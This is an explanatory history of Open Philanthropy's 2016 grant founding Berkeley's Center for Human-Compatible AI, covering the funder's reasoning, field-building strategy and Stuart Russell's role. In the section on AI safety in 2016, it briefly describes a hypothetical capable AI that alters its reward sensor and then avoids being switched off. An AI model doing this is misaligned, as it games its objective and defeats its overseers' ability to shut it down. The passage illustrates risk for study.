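# Open Philanthropy's 2016 Founding Grant to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI

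## What was the 2016 grant, and who was involved?

In August 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grantmaker, recommended $5,555,550 over five years for the University of California, Berkeley, to launch a Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The center was to work on AI safety, which is research meant to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious unintended harm. The main record of the decision is Open Philanthropy's public grant page, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. There the funder emphasized the growth of the field more than any particular finding, and said it expected an academic center to help establish AI safety research as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn about and work on the topic. Inside Philanthropy described the grant as the funder's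 biggest in the area so far in *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2016).

### The funder

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007. In 2011, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, GiveWell met Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who were starting a foundation called Good Ventures and wanted guidance on how to give. The two sides set up a joint project, GiveWell Labs, and in 2014 renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project. GiveWell looked for charities with strong evidence behind them, which a research center that did not yet exist could hardly have had. According to Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, the new project instead looked for causes that were important, neglected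 and tractable, and was comfortable with "debatable judgment calls".

Open Philanthropy was still part of GiveWell when it made the founding grant; the legal separation took effect on 1 June 2017. According to GiveWell's *Attachment C Open Phil roles and responsibilities*, a board paper from before the split, GiveWell employed all of the project's staff and Good Ventures covered half of the project's operating costs.

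Open Philanthropy "recommended" the grant in the literal sense: its staff investigate a possible grant and decide whether to back it, and then another body pays. Karnofsky explained in 2017 that the payer had been Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity whose donor advises on where the money goes. The grant page does not name the payer for CHAI, but it was probably Good Ventures. In practice, recommending a grant was close to making it, because Good Ventures has no full-time staff and relies on outside recommendations. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes the organization as having worked for most of its history "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Tuna herself worked on choosing causes for the project. So Open Philanthropy made the decision to support CHAI, whichever account the money came from.

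The organization shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in late 2019. On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, to signal that it now advises many donors besides Tuna and Moskovitz.

Open Philanthropy had close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of the people who worried about advanced AI in 2016 belonged to that movement. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published that May, Karnofsky counted these ties as an advantage because they gave his staff access to the people who had thought longest about the problem. Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI program, had worked at two of the movement's research organizations and been a research associate at a third. Karnofsky also listed the ties among his reservations, because he saw a risk that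 Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber" where its closest advisors and the effective altruism community reinforced its views.

### The founding team

Russell was Professor of Computer Science and Smith-Zadeh Professor in Engineering at Berkeley, and had co-written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. He had also become a public advocate of AI safety research. Conn (2016) noted in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that Russell sat on the science advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had already funded some of his work.

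The grant page names seven others as "co-Principal Investigators and collaborators". (A principal investigator is the researcher responsible for a funded project.) Three were at Berkeley. Pieter Abbeel, an associate professor of computer science, ran a robotics laboratory. *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?* (Khan, 2016) showed one of the laboratory's robots planning and then doing the laundry. Anca Dragan was an assistant professor of computer science. Tom Griffiths, a professor of psychology and cognitive science, was the only one of the eight outside computer science.

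Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern were computer science professors at Cornell who worked on decision theory, the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain. *Teaching human values to artificial intelligences* (Steele, 2016) describes a recent project of Selman's, with funding from Elon Musk, to make self-driving cars safer, where the car must decide whether passing a slow vehicle is worth the risk. Halpern was interested in uncertainty and how far large amounts of data, including data on human behavior, could reduce it. Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja, AI researchers at the University of Michigan, completed the group. Russell expected to add people from economics, philosophy and the social sciences later.

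All eight held professorships in established departments. That was unusual for a group working on AI safety in 2016.

### AI safety in 2016

Karnofsky's May 2016 post divided the dangers of advanced AI into misuse, where someone uses a powerful system to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend. Technical work on AI safety dealt mostly with accidents. Karnofsky illustrated them with reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial to maximize a numerical reward. A program that learns an Atari game takes the score as its reward, and usually ends up playing well. A far more capable program with access to the real world could instead alter the sensor that reports the reward, so that it always showed the maximum, and then avoid being switched off. This would formally solve the problem its designers set. Testing might not reveal the danger,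 because a weaker version would never find this strategy.

Very few people worked on such questions. Coefficient Giving's 2015 survey of the cause, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listed five organizations, three of them too new to have a budget figure. The other two were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with revenue of about $1.2 million in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, with roughly $1 million a year. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated how funding grew after that. The breakdown, in millions of dollars, is as follows:

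| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research, nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| Technical research, industry | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Technical research, universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Strategy, ethics, outreach and other | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.90 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

These numbers are rough. The estimate covers only groups that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, and leaves out mainstream computer science that might help, such as work on software verification. The industry row relies on a guess of $300,000 per researcher. By this estimate, the full founding grant equaled about 85 percent of the field's 2016 spending. Spread evenly over five years, it came to $1.1 million a year, about a sixth of the field's 2016 spending and nearly as much as that year's total spending on technical work at universities.

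The universities row starts at zero, and the other evidence also suggests that few mainstream AI researchers were working on safety. Karnofsky found "fairly little intersection" between the staff of the safety organizations and people with substantial experience in mainstream AI and machine learning. MIRI is the clearest example. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and, by Open Philanthropy's account, spent several years mainly on explaining the problem to the public and to intellectuals. It turned to technical research only in 2013, and that work was highly theoretical. It announced a machine learning agenda in May 2016, three months before CHAI opened. By then, Karnofsky and his colleagues had spoken with 25 AI and machine learning researchers, most of them tenure-track academics or senior staff at private laboratories. Most did not seem to have spent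 significant time on the risks, although they were generally friendly to Open Philanthropy's aims.

AI laboratories were beginning to take an interest in safety, but very few people worked on it. Musk was putting time and money into OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company. OpenAI's safety work picked up pace in 2016, according to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out practical research questions, appeared the same year. AI Impacts estimated that by the end of 2016 Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived, and that OpenAI and Google Brain probably had about one each. MIRI, the largest AI safety group, had seven research fellows.

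### What a university center does

A center like this is part of a university and has no separate legal existence. Its professors keep their departmental posts, their teaching and most of their salaries. Outside money pays for PhD students, postdocs (researchers on short contracts after the doctorate), research scientists, and staff who run events and handle paperwork. Russell told Conn that he hoped to recruit strong doctoral students and postdocs, and through them train a first generation of researchers for the field.

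Later grants addressed the same needs. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $403,890 for a separate nonprofit to hire contractors and part-time employees to assist CHAI, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* lists a further $200,000 for graduate student and postdoc research. The center also took time to staff. According to the dates in Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, it held its first annual workshop in May 2017, gained an assistant director that October, and got its first research scientist, Andrew Critch, in March 2018. Critch came from MIRI, where he had been on leave to help launch the center.

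A project grant, by contrast, pays particular people for a stated piece of work and ends when the work is done. Open Philanthropy had already funded such grants. In August 2015 it gave $1,186,000 toward a call for proposals by the Future of Life Institute, the first wave of a $10 million program that Musk was funding. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* describes a competition mainly for research projects by individuals and small teams, though the institute also invited proposals for centers on AI policy. AI Impacts expected many of these projects to close during 2017, which would leave the people they had trained looking for new places to work.

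A center can be that place. It can take on a student before anyone knows what the thesis will be about, and five years is roughly the length of an American PhD. But the funder can specify much less in advance about the work it is funding. It has to trust the director to choose good people and good questions, and if hiring goes slowly, the money goes unspent.

### From priority to launch

Open Philanthropy's interest in Russell predated its interest in a center. GiveWell published notes of a conversation with him on AI risk from 28 February 2014, and the grant page mentions several later discussions of possible support for his work. A Berkeley center became a concrete proposal only in 2016:

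- **29 April 2016.** Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, announces that risks from advanced AI will be a major priority for the year. Dewey is to work on them full-time, with significant time from Karnofsky and his colleague Nick Beckstead.
- **6 May 2016.** Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines "transformative AI", roughly AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. His full case for the priority appears the same month, and names academic centers among the things the funder might support.
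- **After the decision on priorities.** Open Philanthropy and Russell begin to discuss a new center in concrete terms.
- **29 August 2016.** Berkeley announces CHAI. The Center for Human-Compatible AI gives this date for both the launch and the grant in its own news list; the grant page has only "August 2016".

The grant came sooner than Open Philanthropy had led people to expect. Its April plan set a target of at least $10 million in grants each for biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare. It set no such target for AI, where the main goal was to lay the groundwork for later years. In May, Karnofsky warned that he saw few grants ready to make and that it "could be a long time" before large sums went out. Less than four months later, Open Philanthropy had committed more than $5.5 million to a single center. Years of earlier conversations with Russell probably explain much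 of the speed.

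## Why did Open Philanthropy want AI safety to become an academic field?

Open Philanthropy cared more about having more AI safety researchers than about what exactly they would find. In 2016 nobody knew what very capable AI systems would look like, so nobody could say which technical results would matter. A larger group of competent people who had already thought about the dangers seemed useful in almost any future. Karnofsky reached this position in May 2016 by judging AI risk against Open Philanthropy's usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability.

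### The case for working on AI risk

The argument for importance began with Karnofsky's forecast of at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He called this estimate moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1 percent or more. Under his detailed definition, AI would count as transformative if, for example, it could do the work of most of the world's full-time jobs for about what human workers cost.

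Karnofsky based the 10 percent figure mainly on long discussions with three technical advisors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three other early-career researchers were drafting a list of "core open problems" in AI, the kinds of reasoning that people could do but machines could not. The list did not look especially long. Several of the problems seemed likely to share solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the group's views suggested a chance of at least 10 percent. Surveys of AI experts were consistent with that figure, but Karnofsky gave them less weight because he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff. The group had not published its list, and he did not expect outsiders to come to his view unless they built similar relationships with experts.

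He considered twenty years a short time for a philanthropist because new fields and institutions take so long to produce results. Without the forecast, he would still have wanted to work on AI risk, but as a lower priority.

Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm, and his rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely. His case therefore relied on the size of the stakes. An expected-value calculation multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, so a small chance of lasting damage to civilization can outweigh a large chance of some ordinary benefit. This reasoning is easy to abuse, since a big enough imagined disaster will justify almost any expense. Karnofsky had criticized such arguments himself, including arguments about AI. He replied that his 10 percent estimate for transformative AI within 20 years came from a real investigation and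 could have been lower. For instance, he would have given 5 percent or less to meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat in the same period. That seems a fair defense of the estimate. But the calculation also depends on the chance that such AI leads to a catastrophe, and he gave no number for that.

Karnofsky considered AI safety neglected. He knew of only one other large private funder, Musk, and he blamed the shortage of safety work in mainstream AI on the field's incentives, which "culturally and institutionally" gave researchers few reasons to engage. This was a reason to fund universities. If leading researchers were staying away because their own field did not reward the work, another independent nonprofit was unlikely to bring them in.

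His main doubt had long been tractability. He used to think that by the time transformative AI arrived, its methods would have changed so much that earlier safety work would be irrelevant. He changed his mind because that objection is weaker if the technology might arrive within 20 years, and because his conversations had persuaded him that there were concrete problems to work on. These included how a system could learn what people value by watching how they behave, and how it could detect that its surroundings no longer resemble its training data.

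Funding AI safety still had a good chance of achieving nothing. Karnofsky accepted that because of a policy he called hits-based giving, which meant making risky grants in the expectation that a few large successes would outweigh many failures. In an essay on the policy, Open Philanthropy compared two imaginary grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other with a 90 percent chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Under the policy, the two are equally good because each prevents 500 deaths on average. The essay's real examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. Hits-based giving explains why Open Philanthropy could fund AI safety, but it is less help in choosing a grant, since almost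 any risky project can be described as a possible large success.

### Why more researchers could pay off even if their early work failed

Karnofsky listed several ways technical work done in 2016 might help. A solution might apply to later systems or lead to one that did. The work might clarify how AI systems ought to behave. Or it might simply build up the community of people who would eventually face the problem, which would help even if the early results did not last. A doctoral student who spends five years on how machines infer human goals gets practice at noticing where a formal objective differs from what its designer intended. That skill could remain useful after the student's algorithms are obsolete, and the student may by then be training others.

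He added the condition that the people funded should be doing "good and plausibly useful work", because a community is hard to build without concrete technical problems.

Daniel Dewey made the same case in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). He thought transformative AI was much more likely to go well if a profession had already existed for some time, with members criticizing one another's work, than if it arrived somewhat by surprise, when few people had spent their careers thinking about it. He also argued that field-building could help even if AI advanced quickly. Many PhD students in machine learning already had most of the necessary skills, he thought, so interesting them in safety was among the fastest ways to produce experts.

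Dewey admitted that a funder trying to influence the long-term future gets almost no feedback, since it cannot run history several times and compare the results. He proposed tracking the growth of the field instead. This is practical but a weak measure, because a field can also grow when researchers relabel what they were already doing or when many people crowd into an unhelpful line of work. And if a funder pays for people on the grounds that their results may not matter, disappointing research does not count against the strategy, and it becomes hard to say what would.

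### What AI researchers told the funder

The plan needed academics willing to take part. In the months before his May post, Open Philanthropy asked to talk with 35 AI and machine learning researchers whom its staff did not know well, and spoke with 25. It made a particular effort to reach skeptics and potential critics. About a quarter of those it spoke with were students or junior researchers.

Karnofsky reported finding fewer strong skeptics than he had expected. A couple of the researchers were highly skeptical, and a few prominent people he thought might be highly skeptical declined to talk. The staff came away slightly more positive about the cause.

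This sample suggests that Open Philanthropy would not meet widespread hostility, but it doesn't establish what share of the field agreed. If all ten of the missing conversations would have been with strong skeptics, adding the couple whom the staff did meet would give about 12 skeptics out of 35, or a third. The true share was probably lower, since some of the ten may have been busy, but the 25 conversations cannot rule out a third. The circumstances also favored agreement. The conversations were confidential and often short, most of the researchers had not thought much about the subject, and the people asking the questions had money to give away. Researchers could also generally support a funder's goals without being willing to change their own research.

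Grace, Salvatier and colleagues were running a much larger survey at the same time. In May and June 2016, they contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21 percent) replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Some of the team worked at organizations concerned with AI risk, but their invitation did not mention the survey's subject, which made it less likely that only people interested in it would answer. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give research on minimizing AI's risks a higher priority, and 12 percent wanted a lower one. This supports Karnofsky's impression that the field was mostly open to the idea.

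On average, the survey's respondents gave a 10 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within nine years. Others, asked the logically similar question of when every occupation would be automated, gave a 10 percent chance within 20 years. Both milestones are more demanding than "transformative AI", so Karnofsky's forecast was not extreme by the standards of the field. But the gap between the two answers suggests that nobody's forecast deserved much trust.

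Another survey from 2016 shows skepticism that 25 conversations could miss. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 replied, of whom 67.5 percent said in more than 25 years and 25 percent said never. Etzioni concluded that most experts did not see a threat. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that a danger can be distant and still serious. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years". The objection is right about that majority, since somebody who put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 10 percent would naturally have chosen the same answer. It is harder to apply to the quarter who said "never", who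 were among the most established people in the field.

### The 2015 competition

Applying for a grant takes more commitment than having a conversation, and the Future of Life Institute's competition had already tested whether academics would apply. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes it as the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. The institute had about $6 million of Musk's money for this round. Writing for the institute, Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that by the end of March 2015 about 300 applicants had asked for a total of about $100 million, nearly 17 times as much. Reviewers invited roughly the best quarter to submit full proposals. In July, Tegmark (2015) announced 37 winning teams and about $7 million in awards over three years in *And the winners are…*.

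Open Philanthropy followed the process closely and added $1,186,000 when it became clear that $6 million would not fund all the promising proposals. It did not want nontechnical staff choosing the research, so Amodei joined the expert review panel. GiveWell also recorded another motive for adding the money, the concern that a good applicant who was turned away might lose interest in AI safety altogether.

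The number of applications was encouraging, but staff found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the institute's summary had implied. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Deep learning, the source of most of the recent progress in AI, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. GiveWell suspected that small budgets were partly responsible, because the institute had told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance. Many of the winning projects lasted three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, which is less than the cost of one graduate student, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). The competition attracted many academics who would accept money for safety research, but it was less successful with the leading machine learning groups that the funder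 most wanted to reach.

The 2017 update also reported that grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organized or taken part in 87 workshops. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, and six of those eight seemed to be going fairly well. Open Philanthropy judged its own effect on the wider field to be fairly small, since the competition would have gone ahead anyway. It had also become more worried about researchers who described a project as safety work and then did what they would have done regardless. So some of the $100 million in demand was probably demand for research money of any kind. Open Philanthropy published this worry seven months after the founding grant, and it is unclear how far its staff already shared it in August 2016.

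### Why a center?

Open Philanthropy's grant page, *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), gives three reasons for creating a center. The center might help newcomers learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it. It might also allow people already working on safety to spend more of their time on it and do better research. Finally, Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI.

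A university could admit doctoral students and give the subject the standing that comes with a place in a leading computer science department. A nonprofit could do neither, though it could also have paid researchers to spend more time on safety. That standing mattered because of the incentives Karnofsky had described. It also depended on who ran the center, which is one reason Open Philanthropy wanted Russell.

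In a 2017 talk, Dewey explained why academics had not started the field themselves. He compared the problem to "chickens and eggs". Students who want to work on safety need professors to supervise them. Professors need interested students and workshops where other people will take the work seriously. But professors and students organize those workshops, so each group has reason to wait for the other.

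A funder can break the circle by paying for several of these things at once, and a center puts them in one place. Karnofsky's May 2016 plans for Open Philanthropy also mentioned requests for proposals, workshops and fellowships. By the time of Dewey's talk, Open Philanthropy had made another large grant, to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, and had held a workshop for current and potential grantees. It hoped to launch a PhD fellowship that fall.

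Dewey was less confident about strategic questions, such as how governments and companies should behave as AI becomes more powerful. He said Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field", because no existing discipline had people with the right mix of knowledge. Machine learning departments were the obvious place for technical safety research, since people there already had most of the skills but lacked a reason to use them on safety.

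### Do centers build fields?

Open Philanthropy also wrote on the grant page that an "in-progress investigation" had given it the impression that new academic centers were a very common part of past successful philanthropic efforts to build fields. Luke Muehlhauser, a staff member who had previously run MIRI, conducted the investigation. He announced the finished study in *New Report on Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) in April 2017, eight months after the grant.

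The fullest case study in Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) was bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology. According to Muehlhauser, the field's first major institute was the Hastings Center, founded in 1969 with substantial early money from the Rockefeller Foundation. It hired researchers, ran workshops, took in visiting scholars and started what became the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. The institute's early hires wrote two of the most influential documents in the field. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84 percent of medical schools did. Muehlhauser estimated that philanthropists and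 other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on the field through the 1970s, and thought it would have grown much more slowly without the philanthropists.

Bioethics is good evidence that centers can help a field grow, but it is an awkward model for AI safety. Bioethicists succeeded largely because American doctors had neglected medical ethics, which allowed philosophers, theologians and others to take over the subject, and many doctors resented this. Robert Baker's history, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, adds that medical societies in Europe kept control of medical ethics and bioethicists there remained marginal. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, wanted machine learning researchers to take up AI safety themselves.

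Law and economics, which applies economic analysis to legal rules, is a closer match because it grew inside an established discipline. The legal scholar Henry Manne created the first law-school center for it and started seminars that taught economics to law professors and judges. In the 1980s the Olin Foundation began funding programs, and sometimes whole centers, at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to keep up, and at least eight more had Olin money by 1989. If AI safety followed the same path, a center at Berkeley would be valuable mostly because Stanford or MIT might copy it. But law and economics had other advantages, since its first scholars found important results easily and the wider conservative legal movement it belonged to also drew on corporate money.

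Muehlhauser's two examples of failure, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, suggest which tactics to avoid. Cryonicists freeze people who have died, hoping that future medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines. Advocates of both courted popular attention before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in the nearest established fields. Those scientists pushed back. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists kept cryonics supporters out of their professional societies and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. The national nanotechnology program that the United States set up in 2003 largely excluded Eric Drexler, who had founded the field of molecular nanotechnology.

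AI safety was in a worryingly similar position. By 2016 the risks of advanced AI had received heavy press coverage, but there was little technical work on them, and most of it came from outside the mainstream. A center run by respected AI professors was a sensible precaution against the same kind of feud. Muehlhauser stressed, though, that he did not know how much the hostility had affected the two earlier fields. They may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful.

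None of this establishes that centers cause fields to grow. Muehlhauser drew his candidates largely from existing collections of notable philanthropy, including lists of its successes. He then chose cases that had good sources and resembled AI safety as it looked in mid-2016. That method can show that centers are common among successes, but to learn whether they help, one must also know how common they are among failures. If eight in ten successful efforts and eight in ten failed ones included a center, having a center would not predict success. This is possible, because Muehlhauser counted centers among the "obvious" methods that funders usually try. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly, but called his other case studies quicker and more likely to be mistaken.

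He concluded that the obvious methods "often work". That is somewhat weaker support than the grant page might lead a reader to expect, but it is enough to make a center a reasonable choice, because Open Philanthropy needed only some reason to think that a center was a normal and tested way to start a field.

### Karnofsky's reservations

Karnofsky took the danger of an echo chamber seriously, and he had reason to. The three advisors behind his 10 percent estimate were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. The 2015 competition involved similar ties. Dewey helped the institute run it before he joined Open Philanthropy, and several applicants were friends or former colleagues of its staff.

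Karnofsky answered that excluding friends would sacrifice too much. If a few grants produce most of the good, and the people who best understand a neglected subject tend to know one another, then a funder that ignores its friends may miss its best opportunities. Open Philanthropy instead proposed safeguards: staff would tell decision-makers about their connections, look for the best counterarguments, try to understand the main issues themselves, and consult colleagues with no ties to the people involved. The 25 conversations were an attempt to do this, as was choosing people outside the existing safety organizations to lead a center. But the safeguards left the most important judgments with the same small circle. The outside researchers heard Karnofsky's high-level conclusions, often in a hurry, and did not work through the list of open problems behind his forecast.

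He also conceded that planning for a distant and poorly understood technology "could easily be futile". He replied that Open Philanthropy took similar risks elsewhere, for example in immigration policy, where it backed good leaders for years without expecting quick results. He also argued that building a field could be useful even if no one could predict what transformative AI would look like, as long as the field still existed and was working on relevant problems when the technology arrived.

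Serious accidents might also turn out to be easy to prevent, which would make early safety work look like a waste. This didn't worry Dewey, who said that if the funder built a field and the problems proved easier than expected, "that seems pretty good". He was right that this would be good for the world, but for a grantmaker with other causes to support, the money would still have been better spent elsewhere.

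Karnofsky worried that publicity about AI risk could encourage exaggerated reporting and premature regulation, and could turn researchers who opposed such regulation against the whole subject. He also worried that funding the wrong research without support from leading scientists could make people take safety work less seriously. An academic center was a fairly good answer to both dangers, because it would mainly produce papers and trained students, and established scientists would be in charge.

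He said less about the possibility that the work would prove superfluous. Several well-funded AI laboratories had expressed interest in reducing the risks, and he accepted that they might pursue "essentially all relevant angles" themselves. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that companies and nonprofits have since taken on a growing share of safety research. In 2016, though, the laboratories employed only a handful of safety researchers. Anyone who wanted to hire more would have needed people with the right training, and universities were the obvious place to train them.

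## Why did it bet on Stuart Russell?

Open Philanthropy made a separate argument for Russell, the professor who would run the center. It wrote on the grant page that supporting his work "in general" was likely to be beneficial. Its staff thought he was more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI, especially the risks that concerned them most, than "any comparably senior, mainstream academic of whom we are aware". They also considered him an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field.

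The staff's claim was that Russell was both a senior computer scientist and focused on the risks of AI. They did not say that he was the best AI safety researcher, or that his ideas were the most promising. People at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were at least as focused on the risks, and plenty of professors were as senior, but hardly anyone was both. In its 2015 survey of the cause, Open Philanthropy listed its published conversations with three senior computer scientists: Russell, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State. It described Russell as sharing the worries of Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had brought the subject to a wide audience.

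### Russell's record

Almost anyone who had studied AI knew Russell from the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig of Google. By a later count, more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries had used it. Russell earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1986 and then joined the Berkeley faculty, where he worked on probabilistic reasoning, planning, decision-making under time pressure and computer vision. His contributions to inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring an agent's goals from its behavior, were the part of his earlier research closest to what CHAI would do.

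Russell won the Computers and Thought Award, the main international prize for AI researchers under 35, in 1995. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) elected him a fellow in 1997, and the Association for Computing Machinery did the same in 2003. He had also trained good researchers, including doctoral students Eric Xing and Shlomo Zilberstein and postdocs Daphne Koller, Nir Friedman and Nando de Freitas. For a funder that cared mainly about producing researchers, this training record was arguably better evidence than the prizes.

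### His turn to AI risk

Russell had wondered about the long-term effects of AI well before 2014. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away thinking most of his colleagues were not interested in the question. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem* noted that the 2009 edition of his textbook mentioned Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known thinker, and Steve Omohundro, another early writer on AI's dangers.

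The workshop story comes from GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), in which Russell also explained why the field ignored the risks. AI researchers, he said, associated the subject with science fiction and with a fringe that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Some took any mention of danger as an attack on their work, and most were busy with more immediate problems. He thought the main obstacle was that nobody had a technical framework for studying the risks rigorously.

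Russell's standing could help with the shortage of credentials, but not with the lack of a framework. He suggested that about a dozen researchers start work on one at a retreat of one or two weeks. He expected them to need a few more years to publish a framework and get some useful results, after which government science agencies might fund a full program. This plan was far cheaper than a $5.5 million center. He also recommended that GiveWell talk to Bart Selman, who later became one of CHAI's founding collaborators.

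Russell began to make the argument in public in May 2014, when he, Hawking and colleagues urged readers of the British newspaper the Independent to ask what could be done now to improve the chances of a good outcome. Later that year Russell wrote on the website Edge that AI researchers should change the goal of their field from building pure intelligence to building intelligence provably aligned with human values. *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), from CSER, a Cambridge research center he advised, quotes him as saying that the case for concern needs no proof, "just a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility".

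In another essay for Edge, Russell argued that household robots and self-driving cars would also need to share a good deal of the human value system. This was a more immediate reason to study value alignment, which means making an AI system's objectives match what people want. It was probably his most useful argument for a field-builder, because a researcher could accept it and start work without believing anything about superintelligence.

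In January 2015 Russell signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the first 70 or so signers included Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Norvig, and all three founders of DeepMind. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AI Magazine printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Few people would oppose beneficial AI, though, and Open Philanthropy was unsure how many signers meant to endorse research on the risk of losing control of advanced systems.

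*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gave many examples of the research that the signers had in mind. As a co-author, Dewey knew Russell's views at first hand when Open Philanthropy made the founding grant, but he was not a detached judge of them. The grant page does not mention their co-authorship.

### An endorsement that changed Karnofsky's mind

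Russell's support had already influenced Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky described this in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he summarized on the organization's blog eight days after CHAI opened. He first encountered MIRI's ideas in 2007, and for years he gave the most weight to the fact that no impressive experts endorsed them. He assumed that the relevant experts had strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to give them.

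The reception of *Superintelligence* did the most to change this view. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book. Instead it got a lot of positive attention, the criticisms seemed weak to him, and at least one mainstream AI researcher, Russell, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. A conference in early 2015 then persuaded him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

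Russell's agreement was one of several causes of Karnofsky's change of mind, and Karnofsky did not say how much each had counted. Still, it shows that a researcher's standing can help persuade a skeptical funder, since MIRI had, by Karnofsky's own account, made much the same arguments for years without persuading him. A professor's endorsement might also persuade a skeptical department chair.

### What could a leader's standing achieve?

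Recruiting is the most direct benefit. A doctoral student who writes a thesis on an unfashionable topic takes a career risk, which is smaller if every computer science department respects the supervisor's recommendation. Seven other professors agreed to join Russell before CHAI opened, which is encouraging, though lending one's name to a new center takes little commitment. The evidence would be stronger if strong applicants turned down other good offers to come, the seven began publishing on safety, and graduates kept working on it after they left. Even then, Russell's reputation would not be the only cause, since Open Philanthropy expected long-term funding to help him recruit too.

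Russell's standing might also make the topic respectable among researchers outside Berkeley. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky had learned from friends in machine learning that some of their colleagues avoided AI risk for fear of appearing unserious. Russell, who wrote the standard textbook, could raise it without that fear, and others might then feel safer doing so. One could test this by looking for safety work published at ordinary conferences by researchers with no tie to Russell or his funders, and by asking young researchers whether the topic had hurt them when they applied for jobs.

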